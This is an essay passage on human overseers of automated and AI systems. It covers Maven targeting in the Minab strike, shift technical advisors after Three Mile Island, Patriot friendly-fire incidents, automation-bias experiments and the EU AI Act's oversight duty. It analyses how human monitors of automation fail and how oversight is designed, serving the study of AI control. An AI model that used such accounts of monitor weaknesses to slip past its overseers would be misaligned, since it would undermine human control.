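American investigators considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, according to the New York Times. The Pentagon has not published their conclusion. The evidence so far points first to the database, which people were responsible for keeping up to date. Maven cannot correct that database, and a planner working from a printed copy could have made the same mistake.

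If CNN's sources are right, the computer that displayed the entry had also marked the intelligence as out of date, and the commanders overrode that warning. This would count against automation bias, which military researchers have studied in the crews of Patriot missile batteries, as the reason the commanders trusted the entry.

AI may have contributed indirectly. If software lets a headquarters prepare targets faster than analysts can recheck the records behind them, more strikes will be based on old records. CNN's sources describe a rush, but commanders have rushed at the start of wars without AI, and no published evidence shows whether AI caused this one.

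### More software, and possibly more staff

The Pentagon's centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm, according to an official report that Turse obtained. In the same period, the centre lost the database and three-quarters of its staff. These assessments are made after a strike, so the assistant would not have checked the choice of target.

It is also doubtful that slowness was the main problem. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab. In May Cooper told senators that Minab was the only incident of civilian harm he knew of in the Iran war, but Airwars had recorded more than 300. When a senator asked him about reports of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals, he replied, "There's no way we can corroborate that." An assistant that helps nine people write faster still cannot supply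 evidence that nobody has collected or that the staff are not allowed to see.

The changes to Maven are more promising. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's account of a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

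Organisations are sometimes accused of hiring a checker to avoid making this kind of repair. Software can compare thousands of entries with recent images, which 16 people cannot, but somebody still has to correct the database by hand. The new flags also resemble the alerts that commanders reportedly bypassed in February, so the stronger review procedures probably matter more, if a commander in a hurry cannot skip them. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that bad intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

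The organisations that build and use Maven also provide the new checks. Similarly, JPMorgan's investment office ran the model that measured its own risk, and nobody there had much reason to doubt a convenient result. An outside specialist would have been useful for testing whether Maven flags the right buildings.

Some specialists may return. In April 2026 Colby proposed to Hegseth a programme of 70 full-time staff, about 35% of the original number. Nine commanders had chosen that size a year earlier, when Hegseth offered a 65% cut. Under the proposal, every regional command could rebuild its team, and the centre would move from the Army, which had wanted to abolish it, to the Joint Staff, which had defended it. The commanders endorsed the plan, but in August ProPublica still described it as a proposal.

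ProPublica reports that Colby justified the 70 posts by saying the staff would handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people American forces had harmed. All of that work happens after a strike. If the new staff do nothing else, commanders will get help accounting for mistakes, but not the help choosing targets that they had asked Hegseth to preserve.

The commanders used the specialists' advice, and one defence official told ProPublica that without the commanders the programme would be "dead". But Hegseth controlled the specialists' posts, and the commanders' support did not keep the specialists at Central Command for the start of the war. That support may yet bring back a third of the programme.

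## Shift technical advisors in US nuclear control rooms

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, had power companies put an engineer on every shift to advise the operators while slower improvements were made to control rooms, procedures and training. The post was openly a stopgap, but it continued after much of that work was finished. The Pentagon did roughly the opposite when it removed most of its civilian-harm specialists before anyone had corrected the database they might have checked.

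### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

In reactors of this type, hot water from the reactor passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drives the turbine. On 28 March 1979 the feedwater stopped. The reactor's own water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They also saw a high water level in the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the water escaping through the valve. About two and a half hours after the accident began, the top of the core was uncovered.

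For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) built a full-size photographic mock-up of the Three Mile Island control room and had the crew walk through what they had done. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. The operators had made 800 changes to the labels. Their training met every government standard, but only 5% of it took place on a simulator, and the emergency procedures were little help in diagnosing a stuck valve. Malone and colleagues blamed the errors on the equipment, procedures and training, not on the operators. A presidential commission had listed much the same deficiencies and thought they made such an accident inevitable, so the conclusion does not rest only on specialists in control-room design, who might be expected to reach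 it.

The industry had also had a warning 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, lost feedwater and a relief valve stuck open. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at the time, says in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event began almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island.

### A short-term method with no end date

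The new post of shift technical advisor was meant to address both problems. The NRC (1979) gave it two functions, "accident assessment and operating experience assessment". In an emergency, the advisor would determine what was happening to the plant while the operators worked the controls. The rest of the time, someone with engineering training would draw lessons from events such as the one at Davis-Besse.

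The NRC called the advisor the "preferable short-term method" of providing these functions, and said it would consider alternatives proposed by power companies. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (October 1979) covered the lasting changes. It concluded that the whole industry had paid too little attention to the people who run reactors. Its recommendations included reviews of every control room, better training and a display summarising the plant's safety status.

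In November 1980 the NRC clarified that plants might do without shift technical advisors once they had upgraded the qualifications of their supervisors and senior operators and the design of their control rooms. This made it unusually clear that the advisors were a temporary substitute for those upgrades, but the NRC set no date for ending the post.

### Green engineers and licensed operators

The shift technical advisor was a staff specialist among line employees. The operators were licensed to run the reactor and the shift supervisor gave the orders, while the advisor had an engineering education and could only advise. Many advisors were also new to the work.

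The clearest complaints are in *ACRS Comments on the Final Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1984), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the experts who advise the NRC's commissioners. Jesse Ebersole, a member who wanted to keep the advisor's post separate, admitted that some of the "new, green" advisors might meet every formal requirement and still be "more of a detriment than an asset" in the control room. David Ward, the acting chairman, thought it better for the supervisor to have an engineering degree than to expect another engineer to act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency.

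These were the opinions of senior engineers, not observations of crews at work, so they don't show how often operators ignored an advisor. But although Ebersole and Ward disagreed about what to do with the post, neither claimed it was working well.

### The night at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse lost its feedwater again at 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985. The fullest account is the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), written by a team that arrived at the site two days later and interviewed the crew.

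One of the two main feedwater pumps stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. Valves then wrongly closed, cutting off the steam that drove the other pump. An operator tried to start the emergency supply but pressed the wrong two buttons, which signaled a leak in both steam generators and caused the system to isolate them. The supervisor corrected the error within about a minute, but by then both emergency pumps had tripped, and two valves would not reopen.

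Operators ran to locked rooms deep in the plant to restart the equipment by hand. The assistant shift supervisor went to four places to get a small electric pump ready. This took him about four minutes, while colleagues who had walked through the same steps before had needed 15 to 20. The pump started at 1:51, after the plant had gone nearly 12 minutes without any feedwater. Despite 12 malfunctions, the crew brought the plant to a stable shutdown without any abnormal release of radioactivity.

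The shift technical advisor was on a 24-hour shift and asleep in an apartment half a mile away when the supervisor telephoned him. He ran to his car. The rules required him to reach the control room within ten minutes, but he arrived about 15 minutes after the reactor had shut down, as the electric pump was starting. He had held the post since January, and this was his first reactor shutdown. He consulted the emergency plan for the supervisor and made the first call to the NRC at 2:11, but he could not describe the event properly because he had missed most of it.

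### Whether an advisor in the room would have helped

The NRC's investigators concluded that the advisor's help was neither available nor required. Whether it was required is debatable, because the crew faced the kind of question the post was created to answer.

If both steam generators boiled dry, the emergency procedure required the crew to pump water straight into the reactor and let it out through the relief valve. This would have cooled the core but spilled radioactive water inside the containment building and closed the plant for days. A steam generator counted as dry if its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or if its water was less than 8 inches deep. The depth gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so nobody could read 8 inches on it accurately, and the control room had no recorder to show whether the pressure was falling. The computer display that would have shown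 both was out of order. Both steam generators were dry by this definition by 1:49, but apparently nobody in the control room realised it.

An advisor with no controls to operate could have watched the gauges for a few minutes and told the supervisor that the pressure was falling. The supervisor might still have waited. One of his operators had twice suggested the emergency cooling, and the operations superintendent had told him by telephone to prepare for it, but he thought the feedwater was about to return and called emergency cooling "a pretty drastic step". He was right about the feedwater, and the available analyses suggested that the crew had at least half an hour before the core was in danger. An independent engineer would mainly have been useful if the pumps had not started, because somebody would then have had to insist on emergency cooling even though it would cost the company a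 lot of money.

An on-call advisor could hardly have done this. Even if he had arrived on time, he would have walked in two or three minutes before the steam generators were dry, unaware of the jammed valves or the wrong buttons. The ward pharmacist could change a prescription in seconds because the pharmacist had heard the doctors discuss the patient. A specialist who checks AI output but joins the team only when called will have the same trouble, because the team must first notice that something is wrong and then spend time explaining it.

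Davis-Besse also allows a rough comparison between the advisor and the other changes that followed Three Mile Island, based on the investigators' findings.

| Change after Three Mile Island | Its part at Davis-Besse |
|---|---|
| Training in how the plant behaves when upset | Helped most |
| New emergency procedures | Helped |
| Meters showing how close the reactor's water was to boiling | Helped |
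| Sensor showing whether the relief valve was really open | Worked, but nobody looked at it |
| Computer display of the plant's safety status | Out of order |
| Shift technical advisor | Arrived too late to advise |

The relief valve stuck open that night too. The operator did not know, because his indicator again showed only the signal to close and the new sensor was about seven feet away. But he closed a second valve as a precaution, 24 seconds after the relief valve had opened. NRC's *Issue 125*, a later review of the lessons from the event, attributes this to the training operators had received since Three Mile Island. The training therefore let him deal with the failure that had ruined the other reactor, without anyone having to diagnose it. This was one event at one plant, and the advisor might have been more useful in a slower accident.

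### Faults that the company already knew about

Toledo Edison, which ran the plant, had told the NRC in January 1985 that the buttons the operator pressed by mistake were among the main items in the control room that needed redesigning. Its analysis had also described an operator error that would block the feedwater in the same way. The company planned to finish the redesign by late 1986. The investigators thought that if the redesign had already been finished, the operator's mistake would probably have isolated only one steam generator. De Agazio (1985), the record of a later meeting with the company, refers to an NRC audit of the company's control-room review in late April, about six weeks before the event.

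Both channels of the safety display were broken, and operators had stopped depending on it because it was so unreliable. The NRC required plants to install a safety display but did not require this one to work. The investigators traced the event to the company's poor care of its equipment and found that the company did little to pursue problems beyond what regulations required.

Toledo Edison therefore had an advisor who formally met the requirement and a display that did not work. Nothing suggests that it put off redesigning the buttons because it had an advisor. Adding an engineer to the shift schedule may have been easier than rebuilding a control panel that the plant could change only during a refuelling shutdown.

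### Merging the advisor with a senior operator

By the time of the Davis-Besse event, the NRC had been considering for several years whether to let one person be both advisor and senior operator. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted that an earlier proposal of this kind was "a move away" from an advisor independent of the operating staff, but supported it. The policy the NRC adopted in 1985 let power companies either keep a separate advisor or drop the post and give its duties to one of the senior operators already on the shift (NRC, 1986). That person could be the shift supervisor or the assistant supervisor, but had to qualify as both advisor and senior operator.

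The merged role gave the adviser more standing with the crew. A senior operator had a licence, experience and the authority to give orders, so the crew could not dismiss the advice as a newcomer's. The committee also hoped that a better-paid and more respected post would attract better people to the plants. Hugh Thompson, a division director who replied to Ebersole for the NRC (1984), expected "greater acceptance by the operating crew", but conceded that someone in the merged role would find it harder to keep a "diverse" perspective.

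Ebersole thought this was too great a sacrifice and cited the Air Florida jet that had crashed into a bridge in Washington in January 1982. He was sure that a third person in the cockpit would have prevented the crash. Thompson's staff telephoned the investigator in charge, who said the inquiry had concluded otherwise. They also cited a presidential task force, which had found in 1981 that a third crew member was not justified on safety grounds and that accidents had fallen while airlines were flying jets with two-person crews.

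This answer works better for aeroplanes than for reactors. Accidents could have fallen because aircraft improved, which would be a reason for the NRC to fix its control rooms first. The advisor was also supposed to stand back and think, whereas a third member of a flight crew may have much other work.

Davis-Besse shows the practical difficulty with the merger. Two people there could have held the merged role, the supervisor and the assistant shift supervisor. The assistant left the control room to start the electric pump, which was probably the most useful thing anyone did that night. If he had also been the advisor, nobody would have been assessing the accident while he opened valves. The supervisor, in the same role, would have been checking his own decision to wait.

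Unlike JPMorgan's model reviewers, who were independent but had too little support, the merged advisor has authority but very little independence. Merging the roles means the crew no longer has to be persuaded to listen, but it also removes the outside advisor. That trade-off is reasonable if the aim is to put engineering knowledge into the crew, but poor if the aim is to have someone question the supervisor.

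### What the reviews counted

A year after the Davis-Besse incident, the NRC surveyed the plants and found that only three had no advisor on shift. Advisors counted as on shift if they were in or near the control room and did not sleep through part of a 24-hour duty. Senior operators with an advisor's qualifications also counted. The NRC reviewed the three plants individually and stopped considering whether to tighten the rule.

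NRC's *Issue 175*, a summary of its work on shift staffing, reports that in 1993 the advisor was on call at 20 of the 79 sites that used dedicated advisors. Either some plants had gone back to on-call advisors or the two surveys counted them differently. NRC staff doubted that someone on call could know enough about the plant's current state. Some companies also gave the advisor a second job during an emergency, such as leading the fire brigade or handling communications, which would take the advisor away when an accident needed assessing.

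In an industry survey, 110 of 113 licence holders responded, and all 110 said their staffing was adequate for two past events that the NRC had asked them to consider. These were self-assessments, however, and researchers who visited seven plants found that the companies had no systematic method for deciding how many people they needed.

According to *Task HF1*, the NRC had planned to draw on experience with advisors before settling its policy, and to evaluate how well the policy worked. The surveys recorded where advisors were and their other duties, but they do not report how often an advisor's assessment changed what a crew did, the figure that would have justified keeping or abolishing the post.

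### When the repairs arrived

Emergency procedures improved fairly quickly. Davis-Besse began using its new emergency procedure in January 1985, less than six years after Three Mile Island. The supervisor said he would once have needed two, three or four separate procedures, but this one led him through step by step.

Changes to control rooms took longer. The NRC ordered plants to install the safety display in 1982. In 1985 it checked six operating plants and found that two had no working display, although they had reported meeting the requirement, and three others had displays that were too often unavailable. By May 1988, nine years after the accident, 15 plants had not finished installing theirs and three had not scheduled the work. Another 55 said they had finished, but the NRC had not yet inspected them.

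Training rules took even longer. Congress told the NRC in 1982 to issue regulations on training. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Worker Training*, describes how the industry asked for a policy statement instead, and the commissioners agreed by three votes to two. The NRC published the statement in March 1985. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, a court ruled in 1990 that a statement was not enough, and the NRC issued the regulations in April 1993. Training itself had improved before then, as Davis-Besse shows. Many companies had no simulator of their own in 1979, but by 2016 every plant had ready access to one and operators spent every sixth week in retraining. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, which makes his view that training is much better somewhat more credible.

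Each repair therefore took between six and fourteen years. The advisor did not replace the repairs, and the documented reasons for the delays are the industry's lobbying, the commissioners' votes and unreliable equipment, not the advisor.

The post may still have slowed the repairs a little. The task force warned in October 1979 that short-term requirements and other safety work had already taken up most of the government's and industry's resources. But the advisor was only one of about twenty such requirements, so its share of any delay was probably small. It is plausible that the post also made everyone more comfortable about running reactors whose control rooms they knew to be poor, but this is hard to test because nobody can say whether the NRC would have closed plants or set earlier deadlines without it.

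The post probably helped in one respect, because the merged role gave power companies a reason to employ senior operators with engineering training. Better-qualified senior operators were one of the two improvements the NRC was waiting for.

### Why the post survived

The conditions for ending the post were vague and set no date. Control rooms can always be better, so the NRC never had to declare them good enough. It had the same problem with "shift advisors", experienced operators who helped inexperienced crews at new plants. The NRC's *Adequacy of On-shift Operating Experience for near Term Operating License Applicants* (1984) records that the industry wanted to phase out these advisors as soon as practical but proposed no date.

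Merging the roles also removed much of the financial reason to abolish the advisor. A company that gave the duties to a senior operator it already had to employ saved a salary, and would save little more by dropping the duties altogether. At plants that kept a separate advisor, someone else would have had to take over the advisor's extra jobs in the fire brigade or on the telephone if the post were abolished.

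Another, better reason is that some events go beyond what the designers planned for. The Davis-Besse investigators concluded that detailed step-by-step procedures are impractical for such events and that the crew has to understand the plant. Better panels and procedures reduce how often a crew needs an engineer's knowledge, but they can't remove the need, and the NRC's original plan seems to have underestimated this.

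The requirement still exists in some form. NRC's *Task I.A*, which the agency last reviewed in August 2026, lists it as issued and mentions no repeal, although the page is mainly a history of how the NRC settled the issue. Companies also recruit people to qualify as both senior operator and advisor, so the merged role is still in use.

Some new reactors may not need a shift technical advisor. The NRC has accepted NuScale's plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 of its small reactors from one control room without an advisor. In this design, natural circulation cools the core after a shutdown, and the crew does not have to restart feedwater pumps within half an hour to keep it safe.

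## Patriot missile crews as monitors of automated targeting

In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American crew operating a Patriot air-defence system in Kuwait had about one minute to decide whether a symbol on its radar screen was an enemy missile, compared with the at least half an hour that operators at Davis-Besse had before the reactor's core was in danger. The Patriot crew fired and destroyed a British Tornado jet on its way home. Patriot systems were involved in two more friendly-fire incidents over the next eleven days.

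Patriot crews were operators, not specialists appointed to check the system. But the Army relied on them to intervene when the software was wrong, so they had to check its output with almost no time to investigate.

### How Patriot chose its targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. Its computer classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. This signal is a coded radio query that equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically.

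In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against a nuclear attack at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. Early studies that Hawley worked on concluded that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the mode. This changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step of an interception.

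In 2003 Patriot batteries were assigned to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that crews followed a largely automatic procedure and had learned in training to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

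With those proportions, many of even an excellent classifier's alarms are false. The board thought Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose they made two million such observations and the software mistook one in a million for a missile. (Both numbers are invented.) It would have raised two false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost one in five would have been false.

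### Three incidents in eleven days

The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March (early on 23 March local time) when the Patriot system displayed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not respond to the IFF query. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and both airmen were killed.

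The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. It thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that its crew could not see. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF, but these might not have helped if the aircraft's equipment had no power.

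The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the target had been a real missile, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and engage early. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, could not see the wider airspace, and had very little information to check the computer's classification against.

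Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and fired at it, but nobody was hurt. Pilots already knew about the problem. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, quotes one who complained that Patriot crews were "locking us up on a regular basis".

The third incident, on 2 April according to FlightGlobal (2004), killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18C. After the loss of the Tornado, units had put their launchers on standby, which let the computer stay in automatic mode without firing and was meant to give commanders a second look at each target. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference made the system report a nonexistent ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know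 or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. Because they were, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for the ballistic missile.

Commanders had in effect given the director stop authority, and he gave it up without realising it. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting the missile in flight, but Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted.

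Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, says Patriot fired at its own side in 18% of engagements (two in 11), while Ding says 25% (three in 12). Ding includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot crew did not fire, so 18% is the better figure.

### Faults that testing had already revealed

Most of the faults behind these incidents were not new.

| Fault | Known before the war? | Response before the war |
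|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF performed very poorly | Yes, from many training exercises | No lasting fix |
| Software could take aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | Yes, from operational testing | No correction, and no mention in operators' training |
| Automatic mode was unreliable in crowded airspace | Yes, from early studies and a warning in 1992 | Army used the mode anyway |
| Interference could create false ballistic missiles | Apparently not | None |

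The second row is the most damaging. The Army could have narrowed the criteria, or at least warned its crews that the computer sometimes made this mistake. It did neither, yet still relied on the crews to catch it. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the IFF problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software grew worse the longer the computer ran, and a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. According to Ding, specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

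Ding blames the way the military buys software. Contractors settle the design early, and soldiers try it only when changes have become slow and expensive. This is a convincing explanation for the delays, and it doesn't assume that anyone judged a crew cheaper than a repair. But the result resembles substituting the crew for repairs, since the faults remained and the crew was the last safeguard against them. Ding doubts that even experienced operators could have greatly reduced the risk, because they had so little time and information to decide whether to overrule the computer.

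American policy required "positive human control" of such systems. Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than having somebody sitting at the console.

### Why monitors lose the skill to object

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among operators. In an email, he described their work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley worked on the investigation, which eventually covered 20 years of Patriot's development. The investigators warned against putting too much blame on the operators.

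Hawley first explains that operators who fire a weapon themselves keep practicing the skills they need to judge a target. When a computer takes over, they mostly watch, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. They notice problems later and take longer to understand them. Over months and years, they also lose some of their skill. To object to a classification, an operator must know how the computer reached it and what could have caused an error, and operators learn neither during a quiet shift.

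The crews got little practice in war either. More than 60 Patriot units had only nine ballistic missile engagements between them, so most crews probably never faced a real missile. The pharmacist on the intensive-care round, by contrast, had regular practice and immediate feedback.

Training could have made up for some of this, but after 1991 the Army shortened it and put less experienced people in the crews. The Army's own board criticised the "rote drills" that remained. Hawley argues that these drills make people brittle in the same way as the software, able to handle expected situations but not unfamiliar ones. He writes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

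Hawley calls his account mostly a personal story, and it does not measure how quickly operators lose their skill or how much training would restore it. He also has a reason to stress the warnings, because he wrote one of them. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he advised caution about the automatic mode, but by his own account this had no effect. A technical specialist on the Army's inquiry later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. That is decent evidence that Hawley understood the problem, but predicting the kind of error is easier than predicting how often it will happen, and he admits his field is bad at the latter.

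### What changed after 2003

The quickest and bluntest change came after the F/A-18 was shot down, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that phase of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles either, so nobody learned whether the Air Force could have given permission in time. Hawley thinks it often could not have.

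The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added oversight to firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. The military also updated the software and displays. For aircraft, the head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure.

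As of 2017, however, training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert at this one. The same kinds of mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that crews had learned to recognise repeats of the 2003 incidents more than to doubt the computer in general.

### Aegis and the airliner

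The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks aircraft and can automate much of an engagement, up to firing the missile. Its most notorious failure was caused by the crew rather than the automation. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship and took it for a fighter.

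*What is Human in Judgment?* says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected the output, which comes close to concluding that Army crews trusted their computer too much and Navy crews trusted theirs too little. Ding's account is more complicated. Aegis supplied the right altitude but did not show whether the plane was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads, during a gunboat battle. The computer may also have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, crew members who asked about the old number got correct data about the wrong plane.

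Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor in the 1970s, foresaw the display problem. He had served on ships with earlier systems in the Vietnam War, and he argued for an indicator of changing altitude until he was screaming at his boss. His managers overruled him, even though he had the right experience and the design could still be changed. They had some good reasons, including crowded screens and the limits of the radar, but they also told him that the Navy had not asked for such an indicator.

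Comparing the Vincennes with the Patriot battery in Kuwait isn't a fair test of two attitudes to automation. The Vincennes crew had about four minutes and the battery had one, but the ship was also fighting on the surface at the time. The ship had a large combat centre, while the battery was nearly alone. The two disasters were 15 years apart, and neither comes with a count of how often each kind of crew identified aircraft correctly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats Army and Navy air-defence incidents together as one of three case studies of the bias. This is a reasonable way to look for causes, but it can't establish which service had the better approach.

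The Vincennes is more useful as a warning about the Defense Science Board's main remedy for Patriot, which was to give operators more control. Its crew had plenty of control but could not easily see the one fact that would have stopped them.

### Experiments with AI advice

Experiments can separate the effect of trust in a machine from other causes of error in battle. In the largest such experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

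After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. It came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored people's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

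The rise and fall is plausible, but few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Skill at the task itself may be more relevant to Patriot crews. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got them all right. This fits Hawley's view that people who can do the job unaided are more willing to disagree with the machine.

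*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and background in AI.

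The study attributes the gap partly to military training, though it does not claim to prove this. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance. The gap remained after an adjustment that included practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also earned a little course credit for taking part.

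The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. It is based on 516 cadet trials, and counting every easy round with AI advice would give about 519 (236 cadets × 5 easy rounds × 44% with advice).

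The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is accurate. But the Army had told Patriot crews that their system was reliable despite knowing about some of its faults, so a cadet who weighed advice sensibly might also have fired in their place.

In both experiments, each person worked alone with one adviser, without a commander, a colleague who disagreed or an apparent incoming missile. The West Point study recognises that standing orders to trust an algorithm more than it deserves could do harm even if no individual is biased, and suggests testing this with teams. Such tests are becoming more urgent as teams shrink. According to the study, one Army corps used Maven, the targeting software later used in the Iran war, to match the work of a targeting cell in Iraq with 20 people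 instead of more than 2,000.

### A sceptic in the crew

No published study appears to have compared adding a dedicated sceptic to a Patriot crew with improving training or repairing the classifier. Keeping launchers on standby and giving the Air Force a veto were improvised attempts at a similar check. The standby arrangement failed within days, and the veto was never tested on another missile.

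A sceptic alongside the operators in Kuwait would have seen the same symbol and had the same minute to decide. Unlike the ward pharmacist, the sceptic would have had no separate expertise, and would have had more information than the crew only if the Army had also provided a link to the wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry thought that this picture would probably have helped the crew to recognise the Tornado as friendly, so most of the benefit might come from the link, with or without a sceptic.

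The Army could run the comparison in simulators. Some crews would work as usual, some would have a sceptic with an independent source of information, some would get extra training on false targets, and some would use software with narrower criteria. Part of the material already exists in a computer-based course for these decisions, which Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings describe in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*. The test would have to count the enemy missiles each crew let through as well as the friendly aircraft it shot down, because a sceptic could protect every friendly aircraft by vetoing every engagement. It would also need long, dull sessions with surprises that the crews had not rehearsed.

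The best remedy probably differs from fault to fault. Narrower criteria might well have saved the Tornado, because they would have taken effect before the crew had its one minute to decide, though with some risk of missing a type of missile that Iraq was not known to have. They would not have saved the F/A-18, because the computer was tracking a ballistic missile that did not exist. In that case, someone with access to a radar unaffected by the interference and the authority to keep the launchers on standby might have helped more than any repair the Army then knew it needed.

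## The European Union's duty to assign people to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require organisations that use certain AI systems to assign people to oversee them. It lists what those people must be able to do, which makes it more precise than the American rule on "positive human control" of Patriot missiles. EU lawmakers postponed the duty in July 2026, so no organisation has to comply with it yet. When it does apply, many offices that have never employed a checker will need one.

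### What an overseer must be able to do

The duty covers "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, credit scoring or education. Others are parts of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The Act splits the duty between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys software to screen job applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

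Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse any output, or decide not to use the system
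- halt the system with a stop button or something similar

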